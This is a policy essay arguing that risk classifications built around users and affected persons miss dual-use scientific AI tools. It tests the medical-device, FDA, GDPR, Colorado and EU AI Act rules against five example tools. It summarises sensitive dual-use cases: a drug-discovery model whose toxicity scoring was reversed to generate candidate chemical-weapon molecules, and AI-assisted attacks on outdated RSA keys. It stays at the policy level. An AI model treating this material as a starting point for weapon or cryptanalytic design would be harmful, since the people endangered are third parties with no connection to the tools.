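# Why risk classifications built around users miss dual-use scientific AI tools, and which criteria would catch them

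## How a research tool can harm people who never use it

Risk classification sorts AI systems by the harm they may do, so that the most dangerous systems carry the heaviest legal duties. Regulators usually look first at the people nearest the product, such as the buyer, the operator, the patient being scanned or the applicant being scored. This approach suits most systems, but it works badly for a small group of scientific tools. These tools serve their users well and make no decisions about anyone, yet they could help someone injure people who have never heard of the tools.

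A direct user is the person or organisation that operates a tool, such as a hospital or a university laboratory. An affected person is someone the tool is used on or used to make decisions about, such as a patient, a consumer or a data subject (a person whose personal data a system processes). A third party is neither of these, but can be harmed by what the tool makes possible. A dual-use capability is one that serves legitimate research but could also be used to cause serious harm. Because the good and bad uses often draw on the same ability, Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, expects any measure against misuse to hinder benign work to some extent.

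Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. For example, a heavy car's extra weight protects its occupants in a collision but increases the danger to cyclists and people in other cars. The buyer doesn't pay for that added danger, and a safety rating based only on the crash-test dummies inside the car would still give it top marks. Similarly, a capability externality is the cost or danger that a tool's capability creates for third parties and that its developer and users do not bear.

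Developers would be expected to spend little effort on a danger that falls on strangers, and the available figures are consistent with this. The research group Epoch AI compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment from before release, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were large general-purpose language models. Among the other models, only 1.4% had documented safeguards. These figures do not prove neglect, because Epoch AI counted only what developers wrote down. Halstead also thinks most biological tools (AI models trained mainly on biological data to predict or design biological material such as proteins or genomes) present limited risks, so many developers may have had little to assess.

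### Misuse and accident

Harm can reach a third party through misuse or through an accident in legitimate work.

Misuse begins when someone with bad intentions obtains the tool or its output. Getting the tool may require only a download. Developers of about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database released the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run a model. Output spreads even more easily. Halstead points out that open-science norms may lead well-meaning researchers to publish papers that draw attention to dangerous results. Someone could misuse such a result without ever using the tool, so checks on the tool's users would not find that person.

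In GovAI's August 2026 report *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that accidents, which require no bad intent, should be taken more seriously. AI is likely to increase the volume and speed of biological work and lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, so the total number of accidents may rise even if each experiment is no riskier than before. Sudarshan and Hersman describe laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious, and misuse as rarer but often more severe.

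The two routes also differ in who is at risk first. In an accident it is often the careless laboratory worker, so the laboratory bears part of the harm and has some reason to be careful. Someone who sets out to hurt strangers has no such reason. Sudarshan and Hersman place a third group between these two, which they call "gray zone" actors: hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories whose intent is benign or ambiguous and who work outside or at the margins of the usual safety protocols. Checking motives would do little to reduce the risk from this group. GovAI therefore proposes requiring biosafety certification for managed access to high-risk models, under which the provider admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

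### More people, or worse harm

A tool can enable more people to cause a given harm, or it can make the worst possible harm worse. A simple expression keeps these apart. Let *N* be the number of people able to cause a certain kind of disaster, *p* the chance that any one of them does so in a year, and *S* the number of deaths if it happens. For small *p*, expected deaths per year are roughly

*N* × *p* × *S*.

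In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people are able to cause an event that kills 1,000, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the expected toll is one death a year. A tool that makes ten times as many people capable raises the toll to ten, and so does a tool that makes the event ten times as deadly without changing the number of capable people. A tool that does both raises it to a hundred.

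Although the totals are equal, growth in *N* and growth in *S* have to be detected differently. An evaluator can detect growth in *N* by checking whether beginners manage tasks they used to fail. Growth in *S* may show only when an expert uses the tool, so a beginner's failure doesn't rule it out. The expression may also understate the risk because it holds *p* fixed. Today's capable people are mostly trained scientists with careers to lose, and newcomers may not resemble them.

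Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest in the long term, though it also counts the design of viruses as a near-term concern. Halstead distinguishes the risks by type of tool. Chatbots might help novices reach what experts already know, while some biological tools could push the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. The two disagree about open-source biological tools, which the Belfer Center lists among the things that lower barriers for inexperienced people. Halstead thought novices were unlikely to operate them successfully because they lack the scientific knowledge and programming skill.

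Both accounts start from a world in which such harm was already possible. Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI. The relevant quantity is therefore uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with a tool compared with the best alternative without it. Only measurement can determine how large that increase is.

### The reversed toxicity filter

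The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry. The organisers of a Swiss conference on new technology and arms control asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to speak about how someone might misuse its kind of AI. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. As a thought experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed that scoring to reward predicted toxicity, as they describe in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

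In less than six hours the software produced about 40,000 candidates that met the threshold the scientists had set. Some were known chemical weapons, which suggests that the scores had some predictive value. The scientists did not make or test any of the molecules, so the 40,000 figure is a count of predictions. An unknown share of the candidates might prove harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of how quickly a design tool can be redirected, but weak evidence of how much closer it would bring anyone to a weapon.

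The case is useful for classification because the tool was ordinary. Drug companies predict toxicity for safety, so that they can drop poisonous candidates long before any reach a patient. The ability that lets a model recognise and avoid poisons also lets it rank them, and removing that ability would make the drugs worse.

The company's own chemists counted as the direct users, and they were not harmed. No one counted as an affected person, because the software was not making a decision about anyone. The law protects future patients, since any promising molecule must still pass through animal testing and clinical trials before approval, as the Belfer Center notes. But that protection begins when a company wants to sell a medicine, so it does not cover a poison that no one submits for marketing approval.

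### Old encryption keys

Research tools can harm third parties without involving laboratories or living things. On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working under human guidance, had found two weaknesses in an outdated form of RSA, a widely used method of protecting data. RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes enormous computation. The outdated form uses 1,024-bit keys, which are numbers of just over 300 digits. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, the company says that keys of 2,048 bits or more, which nearly all modern systems use, remain safe.

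One finding concerns digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update, document or website really comes from its supposed sender. In a closed simulation, the agents forged a signature with 3.5 times less computing time than an earlier academic experiment had needed. The other finding concerns breaking many keys at once and would cut the average computation needed for each additional key about thirtyfold.

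*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes the limits of both results. The forgery ran against a software imitation of a signing device, and DeepMind attacked no real system. The forgery still took 3.2 days on as many as 300,000 processor cores, far beyond the means of an ordinary criminal. The thirtyfold saving comes from a mathematical model of a method that nobody has yet implemented.

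The people who could be harmed have no connection to the research. Antipov notes that US federal guidance has long ruled out creating new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows systems to verify old ones. Anyone whose equipment trusts such a signature depends on forgery staying difficult, and probably does not know it. DeepMind published the work in two technical papers so that experts could better measure the strength of encryption and reinforce modern standards in time. That benefits the same people, but it also gives those who run the old equipment more reason to pay for a replacement.

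There are other similar cases. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and an improved attack on a reduced version of the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in production. By early December, the US National Security Agency was urging agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption at once, after AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in current systems. Parekh's *AI* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of this and a joint statement in which government cybersecurity agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) also rejects the claim that encryption has been "cracked". On this evidence, third parties have so far mostly borne the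 cost of moving to stronger systems sooner.

An operator can replace a weak key once the weakness is public, so publishing it helps defenders. Toxicology has no close equivalent, because the vulnerable system is the human body, which cannot be replaced.

### Five tools for testing a classification scheme

Five tools make the problem concrete enough to check against actual rules.

- Tool A, software that reads medical scans, takes in an image such as a chest X-ray. It gives out a score, or marks on the image, for a doctor to weigh in making a diagnosis.
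- Tool B, a drug-design model with a toxicity predictor, takes in a target, usually a protein in the body on which a medicine should act. It gives out candidate molecules, with predictions of how well each will bind to the target and how toxic it will be.
- Tool C, the protein model ESM3, takes in a partial description of a protein: some of its sequence, its shape or its function. It gives out the missing parts, which can add up to a design for a protein not found in nature.
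- Tool D, a genome model such as Evo 2 from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, takes in a stretch of DNA. It gives out a likely continuation, or a score that helps researchers judge whether a mutation matters.
- Tool E, a general-purpose model working as an agent, takes in a request in ordinary language. It gives out finished work, and along the way it can choose, program and run tools B to D and explain their results.

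B, C and D are ordinary tools. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of Epoch AI's database. The medical review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes the routine use of tools like B to pick out, from millions of compounds, those most likely to bind to a target, so that laboratories don't have to test each one. The Belfer Center counts toxicity prediction among the standard components of the field. Any competent drug designer would therefore want toxicity prediction, the part of tool B that matters most to third parties.

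Tool E can change the risk from the other tools. In about 2024, Halstead foresaw general-purpose systems that would turn a plain request into the right biological program and turn the results back into plain language, perhaps with a laboratory protocol, but judged them not yet mature enough to empower a novice. Epoch AI now tracks a separate category of research agents that use biological tools. The RSA work indicates how far the programming barrier has fallen. By Antipov's account, two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their errors without manual debugging. The comparison with biology is limited, because expert cryptographers set the direction and the work required no laboratory handling. But if an agent can supply the skill that tools C and D require, a tool that once only increased the maximum harm experts could cause starts to become usable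 by more people. An inspector who examined the agent and the protein model separately could miss this change.

| Tool | Direct user | Affected person | Main danger to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scan reader | Hospital or clinic | The patient | Very little |
| B: drug-design model | Chemists | None when the tool runs | Misuse of predicted toxicity |
| C: ESM3 | Protein researchers | None when the tool runs | Misuse of a design; accident in making or testing it |
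| D: genome model | Geneticists | None when the tool runs | Misuse of a design; accident in making or testing it |
| E: general-purpose agent | Anyone with access | Depends on the task | Makes B to D usable by more people |

Tool A is the control case. Its errors can be grave, but a missed tumour harms the patient whose scan the software read, and user-centred rules are designed to catch that kind of harm. Any risk classification should therefore cover Tool A, but a new criterion is too broad if it flags the tool as a danger to third parties.

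## Reading a classification rule: what triggers it and whom it protects

User-centred rules catch tool A, the scan reader, and tend to miss the other four tools. To see where the miss happens, it helps to take a rule apart before applying it. Five questions do most of the work:

1. What object does the scheme classify: a product, a model, a use of data, a decision?
2. What triggers a class? The trigger is the fact that puts a tool into a regulated class, such as its purpose or its place on a list.
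3. Whose harm counts?
4. By what causal path does that harm have to come about?
5. What is exempt?

Readers can easily confuse the question of whom a rule protects with the question of how harm must come about for the rule to apply. A scheme can cover harm to everyone in a country and still miss a weapon if it only covers harm from tools that malfunction. The answers to both questions tend to be in definitions and scope clauses, and sometimes in a footnote, separate from the duties that get most of the attention.

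### Patients

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed a grid for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The grid sorts software into categories from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest impact), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the decision about care.

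| What the output does | Patient in critical condition | Patient in serious condition | Patient in non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | Category IV | Category III | Category II |
| Drives management of care | Category III | Category II | Category I |
| Informs management of care | Category II | Category I | Category I |

Output "drives" management when it guides the next test or treatment, for example as an aid to diagnosis. It "informs" management when nobody will act on it soon. Software that analyses brain images to determine the treatment for an acute stroke belongs in category IV. Tool A gives a doctor marks or a score to weigh, so it would "drive" management and fall in category III for a critical condition and category II for a serious one. The grid provides a shared vocabulary but has no legal force of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)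 reproduces it in its *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*.

The grid covers software with a medical purpose, and it is triggered by the maker's own statement of what the software is for. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the grid, therefore treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. The same code can fall in category III under one label and outside the grid under another. Tools B, C and D normally fall outside it because their makers offer them to chemists and biologists, not for diagnosing or treating anyone. If a company sold a genome model to interpret patients' mutations, the grid would apply. The seriousness of the patient's disease would then decide the category, and the model's ability to write new DNA would not affect it.

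The IMDRF grid covers harm to people other than the patient. It includes public health, and one of its examples for category IV, the strictest, is software that screens for outbreaks of a highly communicable disease. But the grid covers only harm caused by bad information, such as a missed outbreak, so it has no category for a tool that could help someone start an outbreak.

In the 2025 supplement, IMDRF also asks makers to consider indirect harm, but it mainly uses the term for a loss of effectiveness, such as bias that develops in a decision-making system, rather than for harm to third parties. The supplement covers hostile people as a cybersecurity problem, in which they exploit a weakness in the device and endanger its own patients. Someone who uses a design tool to make a poison doesn't need such a weakness, because the tool can be working exactly as its maker built it.

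The 2014 grid also keeps each piece of software in its own category even when it is a module in a larger system, which matters for tool E. This means a hospital doesn't have to reclassify everything whenever it connects two programs. But the principle would work badly for a general-purpose agent and a protein model that are more dangerous together than apart.

Binding medical device law uses much the same trigger. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software in class IIa if its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. In the United States, intended use determines whether an AI model is a medical device. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives, also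 start from the purpose the maker assigns.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) comes much closer to tool B, because it concerns drugs. It sets out how companies can show that an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In a footnote, the FDA acknowledges that a drug's life cycle generally includes discovery, but it excludes discovery from the guidance. Innes's (2025) slides of the same title, for an FDA workshop that October, also list discovery as out of scope. Drug Discovery News reports that a 2023 FDA discussion paper had covered discovery along with the later stages, so the FDA chose to leave it out of the guidance.

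The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and Drug Discovery News. Even a final version would not bind companies, because FDA guidance generally consists of recommendations.

For models within scope, the FDA assesses model risk by combining model influence, which is how much weight the model's output carries next to other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. In one hypothetical case, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume would have serious consequences, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so influence is low and the risk is medium. The FDA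 defines model risk as the possibility that an output leads to an incorrect decision with an adverse outcome, "not risk intrinsic to the model".

That definition has an odd result for tool B. The FDA lists reducing the number of animal toxicology studies among the uses of AI that the guidance covers, so the framework applies to a toxicity predictor when a company submits its predictions in place of some animal tests. It doesn't apply when chemists use the same predictor earlier, to choose which molecules to pursue. Urbina and colleagues reversed their toxicity filter at this earlier stage. Extending the guidance to discovery would still not catch what they did, because the definition covers only harm that results from an incorrect decision, and the predictor led nobody into one.

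### Data subjects

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Typical cases are large-scale use of health records, systematic monitoring of public places, and automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about someone. The rule classifies data processing operations by risk, so the same software may need an assessment in one organisation but not in another.

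The GDPR's wording covers harm to more people than its reputation suggests. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that it refers to the likelihood and severity of risks to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. That term includes a stranger who dies in an epidemic, which raises the question of whether an assessor could count that death.

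The GDPR applies only where someone processes personal data, and a protein structure or a candidate molecule is not personal data. Even where it applies, Article 35 requires the written assessment to cover risks to *data subjects*, which brings the analysis back to the people in the records. A hospital laboratory that runs tool D on patients' DNA may well have to assess the risk of a leak, re-identification, or an insurer obtaining the results. If another laboratory runs the same model on bacterial DNA, it has nothing to assess under this law, although that use may be the one that matters for third parties.

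### Consumers

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was for a time the leading American example of risk classification. It borrowed the EU's idea of graded risk but, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), took a narrower view of the risks. It classified a system as high-risk if the system was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about someone's access to listed services such as credit, medical care, housing or jobs.

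Colorado has since dropped the high-risk class. The replacement law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's AI company, x.AI, delays it.

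Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the consequential decision as the law's central concept. To be covered, a technology must process personal data and produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The output must materially influence that decision, by more than a trivial amount, and the decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The relevant harm is an "adverse outcome," such as a refusal or materially worse terms.

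Colorado's act exempts anyone who develops and uses such a technology solely for research, provided the research involves no consequential decision. It also exempts medical devices under FDA oversight, so it does not cover tool A, which the FDA already regulates. Drug companies' research and development is exempt only where the FDA oversees it, and early discovery work may not qualify. The act would not apply to tool B even without these exemptions, because a chemist's list of candidate molecules contains no personal data and involves no decision about a consumer.

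Tool E is a closer case, since a landlord might well use a general-purpose agent to screen tenants. The act excludes conversational technology if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A developer can meet both conditions without considering what biological information the agent can provide.

| | Medical-software grid | US draft on AI in drug regulation | GDPR impact assessment | Colorado's 2026 act |
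|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Software with a medical purpose | A model in one context of use | An operation on personal data | Technology for decisions about individuals |
| Trigger | Maker's intended use | Use as evidence about a drug | Likely high risk to people's rights | Material influence on a consequential decision |
| Whose harm | Patients and public health | Trial participants and patients | Mainly data subjects | Consumers, including job applicants |
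| Causal path | Wrong, late or missing information | Incorrect decision | Exposure or unfair use of data | Refusal or worse terms |
| Outside or exempt | Software with no medical purpose | Drug discovery | Work without personal data | Research-only tools; FDA-overseen devices |

In each column, whether the scheme applies depends largely on what a company says its tool is for or chooses to do with it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" under the EU AI Act, where providers who calculate their own risk have a reason to underestimate it. But Tool C, a protein model, falls outside all four schemes even when its provider honestly describes its ordinary research use.

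### Why capability drops out of the sum

Risk in these laws is usually some combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Gasiola and colleagues find that pairing in the GDPR, in the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms and in its general product rules, and IMDRF takes it from the standard on medical-device safety. Written as a sum over the intended uses *i* of a tool, user-centred risk is

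*U* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the probability that the tool fails in that use and *h*ᵢ is the harm if it does. Regulators rarely compute anything like this, but it describes what they count. Capability-driven risk needs a different sum, over every person *j* who might obtain the tool:

*C* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ × *u*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the probability that the person attempts something harmful, *u*ⱼ is the uplift the tool gives that person and *h*ⱼ is the harm if the attempt succeeds. This refines the earlier expression *N* × *p* × *S* by counting only the danger the tool adds. Someone who could do the damage just as easily without the tool contributes nothing to *C*.

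The numbers in this example of tool B are invented. A company uses the toxicity predictor to check 100 candidate drugs a year. The predictor wrongly clears two of them, and each wrongly cleared candidate causes 0.05 deaths on average, because later tests catch most mistakes. *U* is then 100 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 deaths a year.

Now suppose that 10,000 people could obtain the tool, and that 9,990 of them would never try to hurt anyone. Each of the other ten has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year. The tool raises an attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attempt kills 1,000 people. *C* is 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000, which is also 0.1 deaths a year.

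The developer then improves the predictor so that it wrongly clears only one candidate in a hundred, which halves *U*. If the better predictions also raise the uplift from one percentage point to three, *C* triples. Finally, the developer puts the model online for anyone to download, which raises the number of would-be attackers who can obtain it from ten to fifty.

| Version of the tool | *U*, deaths a year | *C*, deaths a year | Total |
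|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| More accurate | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| More accurate and free to download | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.55 |

A regulator who tracks only *U* would see the tool become twice as safe and stay that way. The open release doesn't change *U* as long as the company keeps checking the same 100 candidates.

Capability is missing from *U* for two reasons. Misuse is not an intended use, so the sum has no term for it. Even if a regulator added one, it would be multiplied by the probability of failure, but misuse does harm when the tool works. IMDRF advises makers to set the probability of software failure to 1 when they can't estimate it, which is cautious for a scan reader. For tool B, this would inflate the harm from missed side effects and still count the harm from deliberate poisons as zero.

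Measuring failure more accurately doesn't remove this limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that no major AI framework quantifies acceptable risk. They propose borrowing from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. An authority would set a maximum failure rate and a range of inputs, and a statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The test treats failures as random and excludes malicious attacks by design, which is reasonable for their case study, an automatic braking system. But a toxicity predictor could easily pass such a test, and the same accuracy would make it useful to a poisoner who reversed the filter.

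Greater accuracy does not always raise *C*. If an attacker's real obstacle is making the substance, a better design may add nothing. More reliable toxicity warnings could also protect third parties by stopping honest laboratories from making something hazardous by accident. In the simplest case, Tool A, accuracy can improve indefinitely while uplift stays close to zero. The formula also has a weakness, which is that it holds *a* fixed. If a tool also makes people more likely to try, raising the chance of an attempt from *a* to *a*′, then *C* leaves out (*a*′ − *a*) × *s*′ × *h* for each such person, where *s*′ is the chance of success with the tool.

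Regulators also have a good reason to prefer *U*. They can estimate a scan reader's error rate from a few thousand scans with known diagnoses. Nobody has a comparable record of attempted mass poisonings from which to estimate *a*, and estimating *u* requires purpose-built experiments. Even the numbers for *U* are less certain than they look, since IMDRF sees no broad consensus on how to quantify the probability of software failure.

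### Whether other law already covers misuse

Legislators did not write any of these laws to prevent weapons development. Officials who review tools that read medical scans have no special knowledge of pathogens, and adding a weapons check would probably slow them down at the job they do well. So it is unfair to call the GDPR or a medical-device rule defective because it ignores tool C. That criticism is fair only for a scheme that claims to sort AI by risk in general, or for the whole body of law if nothing else covers such tools.

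Defenders of the present arrangement point to existing laws against biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban these weapons and require member states to enforce the ban at home. In the United States, developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime punishable by up to life in prison. Such laws aim to reduce *a*, the chance that anyone makes an attempt. This is valuable because cutting *a* by 90% reduces *C* exactly as much as cutting uplift by 90%, without burdening honest researchers.

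The American weapons offence covers attempts and conspiracies, so police who learn of a plan can step in long before anyone is hurt. The usual objection that criminal law arrives too late is therefore only partly right. But the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or never to be identified. Weapons offences also offer no protection against the well-meaning hobbyists in GovAI's "gray zone", who lack the intent those offences require.

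A more serious weakness is that these laws place no duty on the tool's maker. Weapons law, like device law, depends on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a suitable type and quantity. A laboratory that publishes a protein model for medical research falls outside both kinds of law because it intends neither use on patients nor an attack.

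Lawsuits might fill part of the gap, since a victim's family can try to sue a careless developer. The developer would reply that a criminal's free choice came between the software and the deaths, and courts have often been receptive to that argument. Legislatures sometimes tie liability to intended use as well. Under Colorado's new act, a developer is liable for discrimination only to the extent that the customer used the technology in a way the developer intended, marketed, documented or otherwise provided for. The act leaves other kinds of liability untouched, so this clause wouldn't block a suit over a weapon, but it shows how readily lawmakers limit liability by the developer's purpose.

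*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) gives the standard economic account of when rules set in advance work better than lawsuits afterwards. Regulation works better when the person who causes harm could not pay for all of it or might escape being sued. Both are likely when a small developer gives away a model that contributes to a mass killing. Liability works better when private parties understand the risk better than officials do. Developers of biological tools know their own models best, but it is less clear that they understand the danger to strangers, given how rarely Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment.

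Legal scholars have also criticised AI law for its focus on the individual, though with other harms in mind. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to society at large, such as damage to democracy or the rule of law. She argues that European law relies too heavily on individuals to notice and challenge injuries. Her model is environmental law, with its impact assessments and public monitoring that don't depend on a victim's complaint.

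Her argument fits dual-use tools imperfectly. Death from a released pathogen is plainly an individual harm, but the victims had no earlier connection with the tool. Adding "society" to the list of protected interests would not catch tool C, just as the medical grid's concern for public health does not catch it. The comparison with environmental law is more useful. A factory may need a permit because its chimney affects people downwind, and nobody has to identify those people first. But a factory pollutes in normal operation and an inspector can measure its emissions, whereas the harm from a protein model depends on what a later user decides to do. A permit for such a model would therefore have to rest on a judgement of its capability or on an easily checked proxy for it.

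## Classifying the test tools under the EU AI Act

Testing the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act against all five tools is fairer than testing a medical-device or privacy law that way, because EU legislators meant the Act to sort AI by risk in general. Most of its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, for payment or free. A provider must work out whether the Act applies, whether the product is a high-risk AI system, and whether it is or contains a general-purpose AI model. If so, the provider must also work out whether that model carries systemic risk. The Act also bans some practices, such as social scoring, but none of the five tools is built for those.

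The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

### The research exemptions

Two exemptions in Article 2 concern research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Because Article 2(8) covers research on AI itself rather than research that uses AI, only Article 2(6) can exempt tools B, C and D once researchers are using them.

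A broad reading of the research exemption in Article 2(6) would remove much of the field from the Act. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna et al., 2026), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found academic organisations involved in 85% of 383 biological models and companies in 38%. It concludes that the exemption keeps research models largely beyond the Act's practical reach.

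The text supports a narrower reading. Recital 25, which AI Act Explorer reproduces, keeps any other AI system that may be used for research within the Act. (Recitals, the paragraphs of a law's preamble, aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) A general-purpose agent therefore isn't exempt from the Act just because a laboratory uses it.

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the exemption in Article 2(6) covers only "putting into service", which means supplying a tool directly to its user or keeping it for one's own use. On their reading, a university that builds a protein model for its own staff is exempt, but it may lose the exemption if it uploads the model to a sharing site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. A tool that could also be used to develop products may fail the "sole purpose" test as well.

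The Act covers a model given away for free if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under EU guidance on product rules, that is decided case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies the product and with what intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists doesn't count. Wernick and Meding reject the view that academic publishing falls outside the Act because it isn't commercial and legislators promised not to interfere with science, but only the EU's Court of Justice can decide.

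Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers who want to stay outside the Act should publish bare models instead of complete systems and state that the models are for research only. That is reasonable advice for a harmless classifier, but for a dual-use model it makes the legal outcome depend on a label that has no effect on what the model can do. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that such a statement would not protect a provider whose model poses obvious risks to health or safety, and that it suits general-purpose models poorly.

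ESM3 probably falls outside the exemption. Its developer, the company EvolutionaryScale, offers some versions under commercial licences, and *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) treats the largest version as a commercial model that the exemption doesn't cover. Evo 2 is harder to place because a nonprofit institute released it openly. A drug company that builds tool B for its own chemists is doing product development, so it probably can't rely on the exemption either. But the Act imposes few obligations on a provider unless the tool also falls into one of the regulated classes.

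### The high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product before sale. Annex I covers medical devices, and software that informs a diagnosis falls in a class that needs this assessment, so tool A, the scan reader, is high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to exclude software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but this doesn't change tool A's classification, because tool A is itself the product.

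The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of the listed uses involve identifying, scoring or deciding about someone. Critical infrastructure is different because a control system could harm a whole city, but there too the harm would come from the system failing. No area covers scientific research, chemistry or biology.

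The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but Article 7 sets two conditions. The new use must pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed, and it must fall within one of the eight existing areas. A protein-design model might pose enough risk, but it falls outside all eight areas. The Omnibus left this limit in place, so adding an area for biological design would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

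Some of Article 7's criteria for judging risk also assume that the victim has a relationship with the system. The Commission must consider whether people can opt out of the outcome, and whether they are in a weak position relative to the organisation using the AI. Neither criterion makes much sense for someone poisoned by a stranger. Other criteria would work well, such as how many people the harm could reach and whether it could be reversed.

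Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. But this duty applies only if the system's intended purpose puts it in the high-risk class. The maker of tool A, a scan reader with little scope for misuse, must therefore consider misuse, while the maker of tool B, the drug-design model, has no such duty.

Tools C and D would fall outside Article 6 for another reason. The article classifies AI *systems*, and under Recital 97, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Model weights on a download site probably aren't a system. A new Annex III area for biological design would therefore not cover these tools unless legislators extended it to models.

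Even tool A's provider has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed these duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for Annex I products.

### General-purpose models

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. The Act doesn't specify how much generality is enough, or whether a model that is versatile within only one science can qualify.

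Under paragraph 17 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick.

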